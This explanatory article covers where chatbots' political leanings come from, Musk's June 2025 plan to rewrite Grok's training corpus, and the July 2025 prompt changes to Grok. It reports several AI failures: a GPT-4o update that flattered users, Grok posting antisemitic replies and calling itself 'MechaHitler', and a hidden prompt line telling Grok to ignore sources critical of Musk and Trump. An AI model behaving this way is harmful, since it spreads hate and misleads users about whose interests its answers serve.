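# Retraining chatbots to correct their perceived political bias: Grok and other announced cases

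## Where a chatbot's political answers come from

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible UK voters may have used a chatbot to inform their electoral choices. Critics, including some chatbot owners, have long complained that the answers lean to one side. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, promised to overhaul it because it was "parroting legacy media" (quoted in Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Perplexity, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also announced corrections. The significance of such an announcement depends on which part of the system the company changes. Several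 parts shape a political answer, and they differ a good deal in who can change them and who can detect the change.

### The layers behind one answer

Ceron and colleagues use a set of 239 statements that voting-advice websites in seven European countries put to voters. One is that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week, and the researchers count agreement with it as support for a larger welfare state.

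A chatbot's answers are first shaped by its pretraining corpus, the text used in the first and largest stage of training. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of words and adjusts its weights (the learned numbers that turn input into output) until it predicts the next word well. It learns how people write about childcare, for example, in the proportions found in the corpus, and no one marks any view as right or wrong at this stage. Most of the text is not political. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its Olmo 3 model. Ceron and colleagues sampled that model's corpus, excluding code and mathematics, and classified 3.84% of the documents as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning.

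Developers call the result a base model. It continues a text rather than answering a question, and post-training turns it into a chatbot. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of example conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The model will tend to treat a question about childcare the way the examples treat family policy, whether they lay out costs and benefits or endorse the policy. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contains less political content than its pretraining corpus, but that content is more lopsided, with 2.27% of documents leaning left and 0.36% leaning right.

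In reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers to the childcare question, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can reflect accuracy, safety, compliance with a written policy or users' thumbs-up ratings. A company usually combines several of these, so the answers also depend on how it weights them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards in this way, including answering so that nobody could identify the speaker as conservative or liberal.

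Everything described so far shapes the model's weights. An operator can also change the model's answers without changing its weights, through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation. The model processes these instructions together with the user's question, so a line asking for both sides of policy disputes can change the childcare answer in the next conversation. Anthropic reports that its system prompt has a substantial but unreliable effect on Claude's political answers. That prompt applies on Anthropic's own platforms, and outside developers who query the model directly through the API can write a different one.

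Many chatbots also search the web while answering, a step known as retrieval. With the same weights and the same prompt, a chatbot will answer a question about free childcare differently if its search returns a finance ministry's costing but misses the research on parents' employment. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) excludes web search because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. A good score on its test therefore covers only answers the model gives without searching.

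The last source is filtering outside the model, which can block questions that a government regards as sensitive. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 such questions to five Chinese chatbots, each in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and intercepted the traffic between server and browser. They found blocking when the question arrived, during the search and after the model had begun to answer. In some cases the service replaced a partial or complete reply with an error message, but the intercepted traffic still contained near-complete answers that the user never saw.

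### What a change costs

Few companies publish the time and computing each stage of training takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a model with 32 billion weights. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPU chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine, including two for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning consisted of four trial runs side by side for 36 hours, then half a day of checks. At the same price, the four runs cost roughly $74,000. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training in a smaller project took about 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours, or about €8,000 of a total cost of €500,000.

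These sums leave out salaries and failed ideas, and a commercial flagship model costs far more. A company can change its chatbot's tone on politics in days through post-training, without repeating the more expensive pretraining stage. If it promises to change the corpus and train again from the beginning, it is committing to pay for pretraining again.

| Layer | Who can change it | Time and cost | Trace outside the company |
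|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Data and training teams with a very large computing budget | Weeks to months; most of the training bill | A new model; the corpus itself usually stays private |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A post-training team | Days; about $74,000 of computing for Olmo 3 | A new version, often under the same product name |
| Reinforcement learning | The same team | Days to weeks; an extra 21-day run for Olmo 3.1 used about $226,000 of computing | The same |
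| System prompt | Anyone with permission to edit the text | Minutes to hours; almost nothing | The text, if the operator publishes it or users extract it |
| Retrieval | The search team, and anyone whose pages the search finds | Hours or days; usually little | The links under the answer |
| Output filters | The operator's product or moderation staff | Hours or days; usually little | Error messages, vanishing answers, remnants in network traffic |

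### Detecting, attributing and reversing a change

Anyone who suspects that a chatbot's politics have changed has three tasks. The first is to detect the change, which means noticing that the behaviour has shifted and working out in which layer. The second is to attribute the shift to a dataset, a decision and a person. The third is to reverse it by restoring the earlier behaviour.

In an episode unrelated to politics, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's tests before launch had looked good, but a few expert testers had found the model slightly off, and OpenAI launched anyway. By Sunday 27 April the problem was plain. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous checkpoint, a saved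 copy of the model's weights. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly, but identifying the cause was much harder, even with full access to the records. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI also conceded that it had said too little about the update in its release notes. Flattery is conspicuous and users have a chance to notice it in almost every conversation, whereas they would have far less evidence of a tilt on a handful of political topics.

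How well someone can trace the source of a chatbot's political answers depends on their access to the model. A user sees one answer at a time and cannot tell how much the weights, the system prompt and the search results each contributed. Large numbers of users do catch crude edits, as they did in February 2025 with a change to Grok's system prompt, which xAI then withdrew. An outside tester with API access can send thousands of identical questions on different dates, with and without a system prompt, to narrow the cause to the weights or the prompt. This works only while the company labels its versions accurately and keeps the old ones available. If the company has released open weights, which anyone can download and run, the tester can keep a copy and compare it directly with the next version.

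An employee may be able to see the records needed for attribution, which are the prompt's edit history, the training data and the internal checkpoints, but few employees have access to all of them and fewer are free to talk. The owner can order a change to any layer or its reversal, and decides how much of the record others can see. But restoring an old checkpoint also discards every unrelated improvement made since, and a company that has trained a new model on a new corpus has no earlier state of that model to restore, only its predecessor.

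### Two ways to measure a slant

Political slant here means a lean in a model's answers, as measured by a stated test. It isn't necessarily an error, because a model can favor one side on questions that have no correct answer.

The older method of measuring a chatbot's politics is the forced-choice questionnaire, and the best-known example is the Political Compass Test. According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), the test presents 62 propositions on subjects from the economy to religion, offers no neutral option, and uses a weighted sum of the answers to place the respondent on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. The test costs little to run, is easy to repeat, and shows both the direction and the size of a political lean.

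The main weakness of testing chatbots with political questionnaires is that the score depends on who the model thinks is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. On the 500 most partisan items in their Pew survey data, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. Adding one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican cut that to 14–43%, while a progressive Democrat's introduction raised it to only 85–93%. When the models were asked who was probably posing the questions under the default wording, nearly all the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

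They think the models had already inferred that the questioner wanted left-leaning answers and were accommodating that. This is consistent with the scores moving further right than left. But they acknowledge that a model's report about its own expectations is weak evidence of what drives its answers, and a score already well to the left has more room to move right anyway. The practical problem remains either way, because an update that changed only a model's guess about who is asking would look like a change of politics on a questionnaire.

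Paired-prompt tests make the same request from opposing sides and compare the two replies, without asking the model for its opinion. Anthropic's version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including a pair on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. OpenAI's test extends this to five wordings of each topic, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative.

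The main weakness is the grader, which has to judge whether two different essays are equally good. At this scale, the grader is another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Anthropic's comparison and was also one of the models being compared. Anthropic checked its grades against those of OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement shows that the models apply the rubric consistently, but they could also agree because they share a blind spot.

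The two methods can rank the same model very differently. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the mildest left lean of the six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's Political Compass runs. In Anthropic's comparison, it scored lowest for even-handedness, at 66% against 89% or more for the rest. A company can truthfully announce an improvement on one measure when the other has not changed. Anthropic also ran Claude, Grok 4 and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without, so its scores do not compare the models' weights alone.

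### The usual lean and its explanations

Most large models lean left on most tests. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested did so on all three questionnaires. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) places the larger chat models mostly in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, but warns that this does not prove a stable preference in every model. In the role-play tests of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left. Grok came out slightly right of centre, but by a margin too small and erratic to be statistically significant. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' predicted votes with those of real parliaments and reports left-leaning or centrist positions, with a bias against right-conservative parties. There are exceptions, such as Gemini, which leaned right relative to the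 other models when *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared their neutral news summaries with partisan coverage of the same events.

One explanation is the training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. Across eight policy issues, the stances in a dataset also correlated strongly with those of the model trained on it (an average of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). They call this an association. The link is looser than 0.88 suggests, because the four pretraining corpora also correlate with each other at 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it was never trained on nearly as well.

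Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, blame post-training for models' bias. They asked the base and chat versions of seven small open models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its maker's country or region. The sample is small, though, and bias between countries may not behave like bias between parties. Bladon and Bent also say they cannot rule out that base models have leanings that multiple-choice questions fail to bring out.

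Both accounts can be partly right. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) distinguishes a deep bias, which is mostly in place after pretraining and stable from then on, from a shallow bias that each later stage increases. The total share of biased results rose from 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.5% after the final round of reinforcement learning. If political slant follows the same pattern, a company can easily shift a good part of it in post-training, but the rest, which comes from the pretraining corpus, will remain. Outsiders cannot check this on Grok, ChatGPT or Claude because their makers do not publish the training data. Of the open models that Ceron and colleagues studied, only Olmo 3 had records complete enough to trace its development from corpus to chatbot.

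## Musk's June 2025 promise to rewrite Grok's training data

In June 2025 Musk promised to change Grok's pretraining corpus, the most expensive part of the chatbot to alter. He had complained about the training text almost since Grok's launch, and over time he and his staff blamed the bias on several things.

### Complaints and promises before June 2025

Musk founded xAI in 2023, partly to counter the left-wing bias he saw in other chatbots. In a clip in 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a documentary video from a careers charity, he proposes a "maximum truth-seeking AI" called TruthGPT and complains that developers are training AI to be politically correct. Grok followed in November 2023. Musk advertised it as "based", internet slang for bluntly and usually conservatively outspoken, but its politics turned out much like the mild liberalism of the other large chatbots, as Read observes in *Will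 the real MechaHitler please stand up?*

Conservative users soon noticed. Musk Watch, a newsletter that reports critically on Musk, quotes his December 2023 response: "Unfortunately, the Internet (on which it is trained), is overrun with woke nonsense." He added that Grok would get better.

A year later Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and engineer, gave a narrower cause. He said the company was struggling to filter "biased ChatGPT responses" out of its training data and had confirmed that these were the primary reason for Grok's biased answers. This is plausible because people had posted a lot of ChatGPT's output online by then, but nobody outside xAI can check the claim without the training data.

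In February 2025 Business Insider reported on the instructions xAI gave its "AI tutors", who assess Grok's answers during post-training. According to CBS News's summary of the report, the tutors were to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The onboarding documents also said that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but also shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds, from the same reporting, that reviewers were told to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

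Most of this is ordinary guidance. Every developer has to tell its raters what a bad answer looks like, and a rule against false balance is sensible. But the named targets could bias the model. If tutors search for one side's errors and not the other's, they will find more errors on that side, and their corrections will push the model in one direction even if each correction is fair.

xAI had also tried its system prompt. Edits to it in February and May 2025 caused public embarrassments, and the company attributed both to employees acting without authorisation. Some of Grok's answers had moved anyway. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, Grok 2 and 3 had avoided a direct answer since April when users asked who spread the most disinformation on X, a question to which Grok had earlier answered Musk.

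### The posts of June 2025

On 17 June 2025 an X user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reproduces the exchange. Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been "more frequent and deadly", and gave the January 6 Capitol riot and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso as examples. It described left-wing violence as rising but less lethal and often aimed at property. It then cited Reuters and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and warned that biased reporting may distort perceptions and that definitions of violence vary. The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'* also prints this last part of the answer.

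Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false. Grok is parroting legacy media," and added, "Working on it." Three days earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, and within hours of the news Musk had posted that the far left was "murderously violent". When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk's criticism of its answer, it replied that it did not fully agree and cited academic and think-tank figures.

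The next complaint was about Grok's sources. On Friday 20 June the conservative influencer Catturd objected to Grok's descriptions of him, and Grok replied that the disagreement might stem from its use of *Rolling Stone* and Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog that Musk was suing. Musk told the chatbot "Your sourcing is terrible" in a post quoted by Musk Watch, and promised an update that week. The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk vows to update Grok*, a sympathetic account in a conservative outlet, described this as immediate retraining. In a week xAI could have blacklisted the two websites in the search system, edited the prompt or done some fine-tuning, but it could not have pretrained a large model again.

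Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* dates the larger promise to Saturday 21 June and quotes it in full. Musk said xAI would use Grok 3.5, which he was thinking of renaming Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling in what was missing and "deleting errors". xAI would then train again on the rewritten text. He said there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". A foundation model is a large pretrained model on which a company builds its products.

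In Musk's post, Grok 3.5 or 4 would do the rewriting, and the model trained on the rewritten text would have to come afterwards. The release of Grok 4 in July could therefore neither keep nor break the promise. Much of the coverage nevertheless treated Grok 4 as the retrained model. Gold, in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, reported the week after the post that Musk had announced Grok 4 for just after 4 July and that experts feared he was making it in his own image.

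A few hours after announcing the rewrite, Musk asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for Grok's training, which he described as things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Axios found Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories among the suggestions. CBS News notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether it used any of them or what quality checks it applied.

A thread of replies would make no visible difference to a corpus of trillions of words, but it could matter a good deal in fine-tuning or as a guide for the rewriting model. Fact-checking the replies wouldn't solve another problem, which is that the request selects facts by whom they offend. A collection of true statements that all embarrass one side is still slanted, and a model trained on it would learn the slant along with the facts.

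### Was Grok's answer false?

Grok had said that the right had committed more attacks since 2016 and that those attacks had killed more people. It handled the evidence sloppily, but the main datasets support the claim about deaths fairly clearly. They also mostly support the claim about frequency, though the counts depend on what one includes.

In its follow-up reply, Grok attributed 267 incidents and 91 deaths to the right, and 66 incidents and 19 deaths to the left. It cited a study in the journal *PNAS* and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The same four numbers appear in an April 2021 Washington Post analysis of CSIS data, which starts in 2015 and counts foiled plots as well as attacks. Grok presented these figures as a count up to the present, though they were more than four years old, and gave a start date that was a year too early.

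In the *PNAS* article, Jasko, LaFree and colleagues (2022) compared extremists by ideology and found that those on the left were less likely to commit violent acts than those on the right. This finding doesn't give the total number of attacks in any period, and most of the American cases date from before 2016.

The GAO reference is weaker still, if Grok meant the office's 2017 report on violent extremism. That report attributes 62 of 85 deadly incidents to the far right, 23 to Islamists and none to the far left, but it covers September 2001 to the end of 2016, so it includes only one year of the period the user asked about. Reuters is a better source for recent attacks. In 2023 its reporters identified 14 fatal political attacks since the Capitol riot in which the attacker had a clear partisan leaning, and 13 of those attackers were on the right.

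One of Grok's two examples, the January 6 riot, was also poor. The Independent counts five deaths that day, but a police officer shot one of the five, a rioter, and the medical examiner attributed the other four to natural causes or an accidental overdose. The riot was violent, but it doesn't illustrate lethal right-wing attacks the way El Paso does, where a gunman killed 23 people. El Paso accounts for a quarter of the 91 deaths, which shows how much a death count can depend on one event.

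Counts of political violence depend on definitions as much as on dates. A terrorism dataset leaves out most rioting and vandalism, so it captures little of the damage during the 2020 protests that conservatives often have in mind. The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks extremism, counts killings by extremists even when the motive was not political, which raises the right-wing total because white supremacist prison gangs commit many such killings. Researchers must also assign an ideology to attackers whose motives are confused or unknown.

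In a September 2025 CSIS study, Byman and McCabe found that left-wing attacks and plots outnumbered right-wing ones in the first half of 2025, for the first time in more than 30 years. The numbers for those six months are very small, however, and much of the change came from a sharp fall in right-wing incidents. Byman and McCabe attributed 112 deaths over the preceding decade to right-wing attacks and 13 to left-wing ones. The left-wing figure is lower than the 19 in the older CSIS numbers even though it covers later years, so the centre probably reclassified some attacks. Alex Nowrasteh of the libertarian Cato Institute attributed just over half of the murders in politically motivated attacks since 2020 to the right and about a fifth to the left.

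Musk was therefore wrong to call the answer "objectively false." A careful editor would have changed the dates, separated attacks from plots, dropped the Capitol riot as an example of fatalities and, some months later, added that the left was ahead in the first half of 2025. But the editor would have kept the conclusion about deaths. This matters for the rest of the plan because Musk himself used this answer as an example of the kind of error he wanted to remove.

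### How a company would rewrite a corpus

Researchers were already using models to rewrite training text before Musk's post, though for a different purpose. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a small model reword web pages, for instance in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and then trained new models on a mixture of the original and reworded pages. This made pretraining about three times faster on their noisy web data. They split the pages into passages of at most 300 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) because the model tended to lose information when it reworded longer ones.

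Others have used models to rewrite training data on a scale closer to the one Musk had in mind. A model wrote about 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, which Su, Kong and colleagues described in 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot also rewrote training text for its Kimi K2 model. Repeating a fact in different words apparently helps a model learn it. In one of Moonshot's tests, a model trained ten times on the same text answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for a model trained once on each of ten rewordings.

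There is also a commercial reason to rewrite training data. Fortune (2025) reports Musk's claim that AI companies had already run out of human-written training data in 2024, along with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that public text would run out between 2028 and 2032. Either way, a company that can get more out of the text it has gains an advantage, whatever its politics.

The published rewriting methods try to preserve the meaning of the text. Moonshot compares each rewritten passage with the original to find discrepancies. Under Musk's plan, a corrected passage is supposed to differ from its source, so xAI needs another standard to check it against.

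A correcting pipeline would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Split the documents into passages and remove duplicates.
2. Give each passage to the rewriting model, with instructions about what counts as an error and what counts as missing information.
3. Let the model look up outside sources, or else rely on what it learned in training.
4. Have it keep, correct, extend or delete the passage.
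5. Check a sample of the results, mix them with whatever original text the company retains, and pretrain a new model.

Most of the political judgments would be made in the second step. Suppose the passage states that right-wing extremists killed more Americans than left-wing extremists after 2016. A rewriter told to check dates and definitions might improve it, while one told to distrust the legacy media might delete it. The instructions could fit on one page, like a system prompt, but they would affect the whole corpus and, through it, the new model's weights.

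People could check only samples of the results by hand. Ten trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion English words, and reading them once at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year would take around 250,000 person-years. A reviewer could read a random one-millionth of the corpus in about three months, which should be enough to catch a common fault but not one confined to a few political subjects.

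### What the rewriting would cost

Experts at the time stressed the expense. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked at Twitter until Musk fired her, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that retraining from scratch would also almost certainly make the model worse.

The sizes of the model and the corpus give a rough estimate of the computation involved. Let N be the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) and D the number of tokens in the corpus. Processing a token takes about 2N operations, so reading the corpus takes about 2ND, and writing a new version of equal length takes another 2ND. Training takes about 6ND, because it also requires calculating how to adjust every weight.

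The table uses illustrative values of N = 100 billion and D = 10 trillion, not figures for Grok. It assumes that the rewriter and the new model are the same size, that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second (about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100), and that a chip-hour costs $2.

| Step | Formula | Operations | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the old corpus | 2ND | 2 × 10²⁴ | $2.8 million |
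| Write the new corpus | 2ND | 2 × 10²⁴ | $2.8 million |
| Train once on the result | 6ND | 6 × 10²⁴ | $8.3 million |
| Total | 10ND | 10²⁵ | $13.9 million |

Rewriting adds two-thirds to the cost of the training pass. The true cost would be higher, since chips run less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time, and the table leaves out salaries, web searches, failed runs and post-training. The "advanced reasoning" Musk mentioned in his post would also add to it. If the rewriter produced five tokens of reasoning for every token of finished text, rewriting alone would take 14ND, more than twice as much as training.

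Even so, a company like xAI could pay for it. Musk Watch cites a Bloomberg report, which Musk denied, that xAI had spent much of the $14 billion it had raised and had $4 billion left at the end of March 2025. Even several times $14 million would be a small part of that $4 billion. Making the corrected corpus better than the original would be harder.

### The circularity objection

The model judging the corpus was trained on that same corpus. If the training text gave Grok a mistaken picture of political violence, Grok will tend to judge mistaken passages correct and accurate ones suspect. Musk had just seen something similar. He told Grok that its answer was false, but when another user asked, Grok's reply mostly upheld that answer.

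xAI could get around this by telling the rewriter which sources to trust, or by fine-tuning it first until it shares the desired view of what is true. Either would break the circle, but only by putting the judgement of the company, or of its owner, in the place of the model's. Then the claim that a reasoning model had found the errors would no longer be accurate. People would have found them, and the model would have applied their decision a few billion times.

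A reasonable reply to the objection is that a model can do better than the average of its training text, just as a student with a flawed textbook can notice that two chapters contradict each other. The model can redo a calculation, compare a news story with the report it is based on, or look up a newer edition of a dataset. Such checks would work well for many errors in science, mathematics and code, where they often have a definite result. They would also have caught Grok's outdated figures on political violence. But they would not have settled whether to count plots, riots or prison-gang killings, and most of the political disagreement is about choices like those.

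Training a model on a corpus that an earlier model rewrote also makes errors more uniform. The original corpus has millions of authors who make different mistakes, so a model trained on it can learn from their disagreements that a subject is disputed. A single rewriter brings the same habits to every document. If it misinterprets how a dataset defines terrorism, it will repeat that error throughout the corpus, and the next model will be trained on millions of sources that appear to agree.

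Repeated training on model-generated text may pose a related danger. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Nature*, trained successive models on text from their predecessors and found that uncommon material disappeared first and quality then declined. Other researchers have found that keeping the original data in the mixture largely prevents this, as Maini and colleagues did. Musk's post mentions only retraining on the rewritten version, which would be riskier if he meant it literally.

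### Errors, bias and the historical record

Critics also accused Musk of wanting to rewrite history. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, compared the plan to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a ministry alters old newspapers to match the current party line. The comparison is partly unfair, because xAI would be altering its own copies. The originals would remain in libraries and on the web, where anyone could check Grok's answers against them.

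It has more force for people who ask Grok instead of looking at the originals, and X users often ask it to check facts. A training corpus is also partly a record of what people believed. A newspaper from 1935 may contain many false claims, and historians want to know what they were. If a rewriter deletes them, the next model will have less information about 1935. A company could avoid this by adding notes to old documents without changing their text, but "deleting errors" suggests that text would be removed.

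Musk's premise, however, is hard to dispute. Training corpora do contain errors, duplicates, propaganda and advertising, and every serious developer filters them. The corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined also lean left. Dan Neely, the head of Vermillio, a company that protects celebrities from deepfakes, told Gold that much of the content on the internet "already has a certain bent". Chowdhury, a critic of the plan, thought that other companies were having the same conversations and that Musk was just more open about it.

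The main objection to Musk's plan is how he decided what to correct. He began with an answer he disliked, declared it false without giving any figures, and then announced a general correction of human knowledge. That he wanted to change the data is a weaker objection, because there was no untouched corpus he could have used instead. A lean in the corpus is a reason to look for missing sources and test claims from both sides, but it doesn't show that a claim is wrong because newspapers have printed it. Gold also quotes a person familiar with the matter who said that Musk's advisers had told him Grok "can’t just be molded" to his views, and that he understood this.

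### From rewriting to selecting

In July Musk described a different remedy. xAI had changed Grok's instructions at the start of the month, partly to stop it avoiding politically incorrect claims, and on 8 July Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself MechaHitler. Private Eye's *Blaming his tool* reports that after xAI turned Grok's replies back on, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard to avoid" both this behaviour and the liberal Grok he disliked. He said he had spent hours on the system prompt, but too much garbage was coming in at the foundation model level. He expected the next model, V7, to be better because xAI was choosing its training data more selectively instead of using the whole internet.

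On 14 July Musk mentioned V7 again, in a post that LatestLY (2025) quotes. He identified Grok 4 as V6 and promised that V7 would bring a big jump in capability, with better understanding of images and video. He did not mention politics or corrected text in the post.

Selecting documents takes much less work than rewriting them, and developers routinely do it with small models that score each page. A scorer with one billion weights could read the ten trillion tokens of the illustration using about 0.3% of the compute of the training pass. Selection doesn't require inventing missing information, and it leaves the remaining pages unchanged. It can still change a model's politics, since a company could drop every page from Media Matters and *Rolling Stone*. Musk later returned to rewriting with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. His posts of June and July 2025 state what he intended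 to do, but they don't establish what data xAI used to train any later model.

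## The July 2025 changes to Grok's instructions

Retraining Grok on a rewritten corpus would have taken months. In July 2025, xAI tried to change Grok's politics with a much quicker method, editing its system prompt. The result was bad enough that xAI had to explain it publicly. Because of that explanation and because xAI publishes Grok's prompts, outsiders know more about these two weeks of prompt changes than about any change to Grok's training.

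### Why xAI publishes its prompts

xAI began publishing after two embarrassments. In February 2025 users who asked Grok to show its thought process found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee and said Musk had nothing to do with it. In May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI put this down to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. As Czopek reports, it promised to review all future edits and to put the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its edit history. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found few other major AI companies that did the same, Anthropic among them.

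xAI's published prompts for Grok are dated, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a change in the chatbot's behaviour. But xAI uploaded the prompts by hand, and the public record contains only what it uploaded.

### From Musk's announcement to the Hitler posts

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". New lines appeared in the published prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025). When asked about current events or statistics, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It also "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

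Users soon complained that Grok had shifted to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, blamed the new prompt. The May version had already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, but Hansen considered the July wording more aggressive.

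Some of the most offensive answers came before the new lines were public. Over the weekend a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok answered "Yes" and named Jewish executives. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* cites NBC News's finding that an earlier Grok reply on the subject had criticised "antisemitic myths". It also notes that Grok's answers to the same question vary, which makes it hard to tie any one of them to a particular instruction. That same weekend, Grok blamed deaths in the Texas floods on Trump and Musk's cuts to the weather service, so whatever xAI had changed did not stop the chatbot from criticising its owner.

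The worst posts followed on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called the children who died in the floods "future fascists". Grok commented on the Jewish surname, and when a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. Asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes a later post in which he blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning that an old fault had returned.

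### xAI's explanation

Late on Friday 11 July, xAI apologised and gave a technical account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the X bot had accidentally brought back old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, until about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July. This matches Czopek's timeline, in which Grok started disowning its posts at around 6 p.m.

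xAI's engineers looked for the lines responsible by running ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad behaviour stopped. They identified three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI said these lines together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech.

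This mechanism is plausible, because a model told to match the tone of a thread full of abuse is likely to produce more abuse.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in a statement reproduced on *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page. The ablations don't establish quite that much. They show that the three lines made the difference for a model with Grok's weights. Whether a model with different training would have reacted to the same lines by praising Hitler is a separate question, and xAI reported no test of it.

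The line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, as the programmer Simon Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Before the apology, Willison (2025) had guessed in *Grok 4* that the published lines of 6 July were the root of the problem. If xAI's account is right, his guess was reasonable but wrong, because the lines responsible were not in the public record.

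### The wording comes back

xAI withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect after the Hitler posts, but not everywhere and not for long. The following sequence combines the reports of The Verge, Willison and The Decoder.

| Date in July 2025 | Change to the instructions |
|---|---|
| 6 | The published prompt permits politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
| 7–8 | Old, unpublished lines return to the X bot for 16 hours |
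| After the Hitler posts | xAI removes the permission from Grok 3's prompt |
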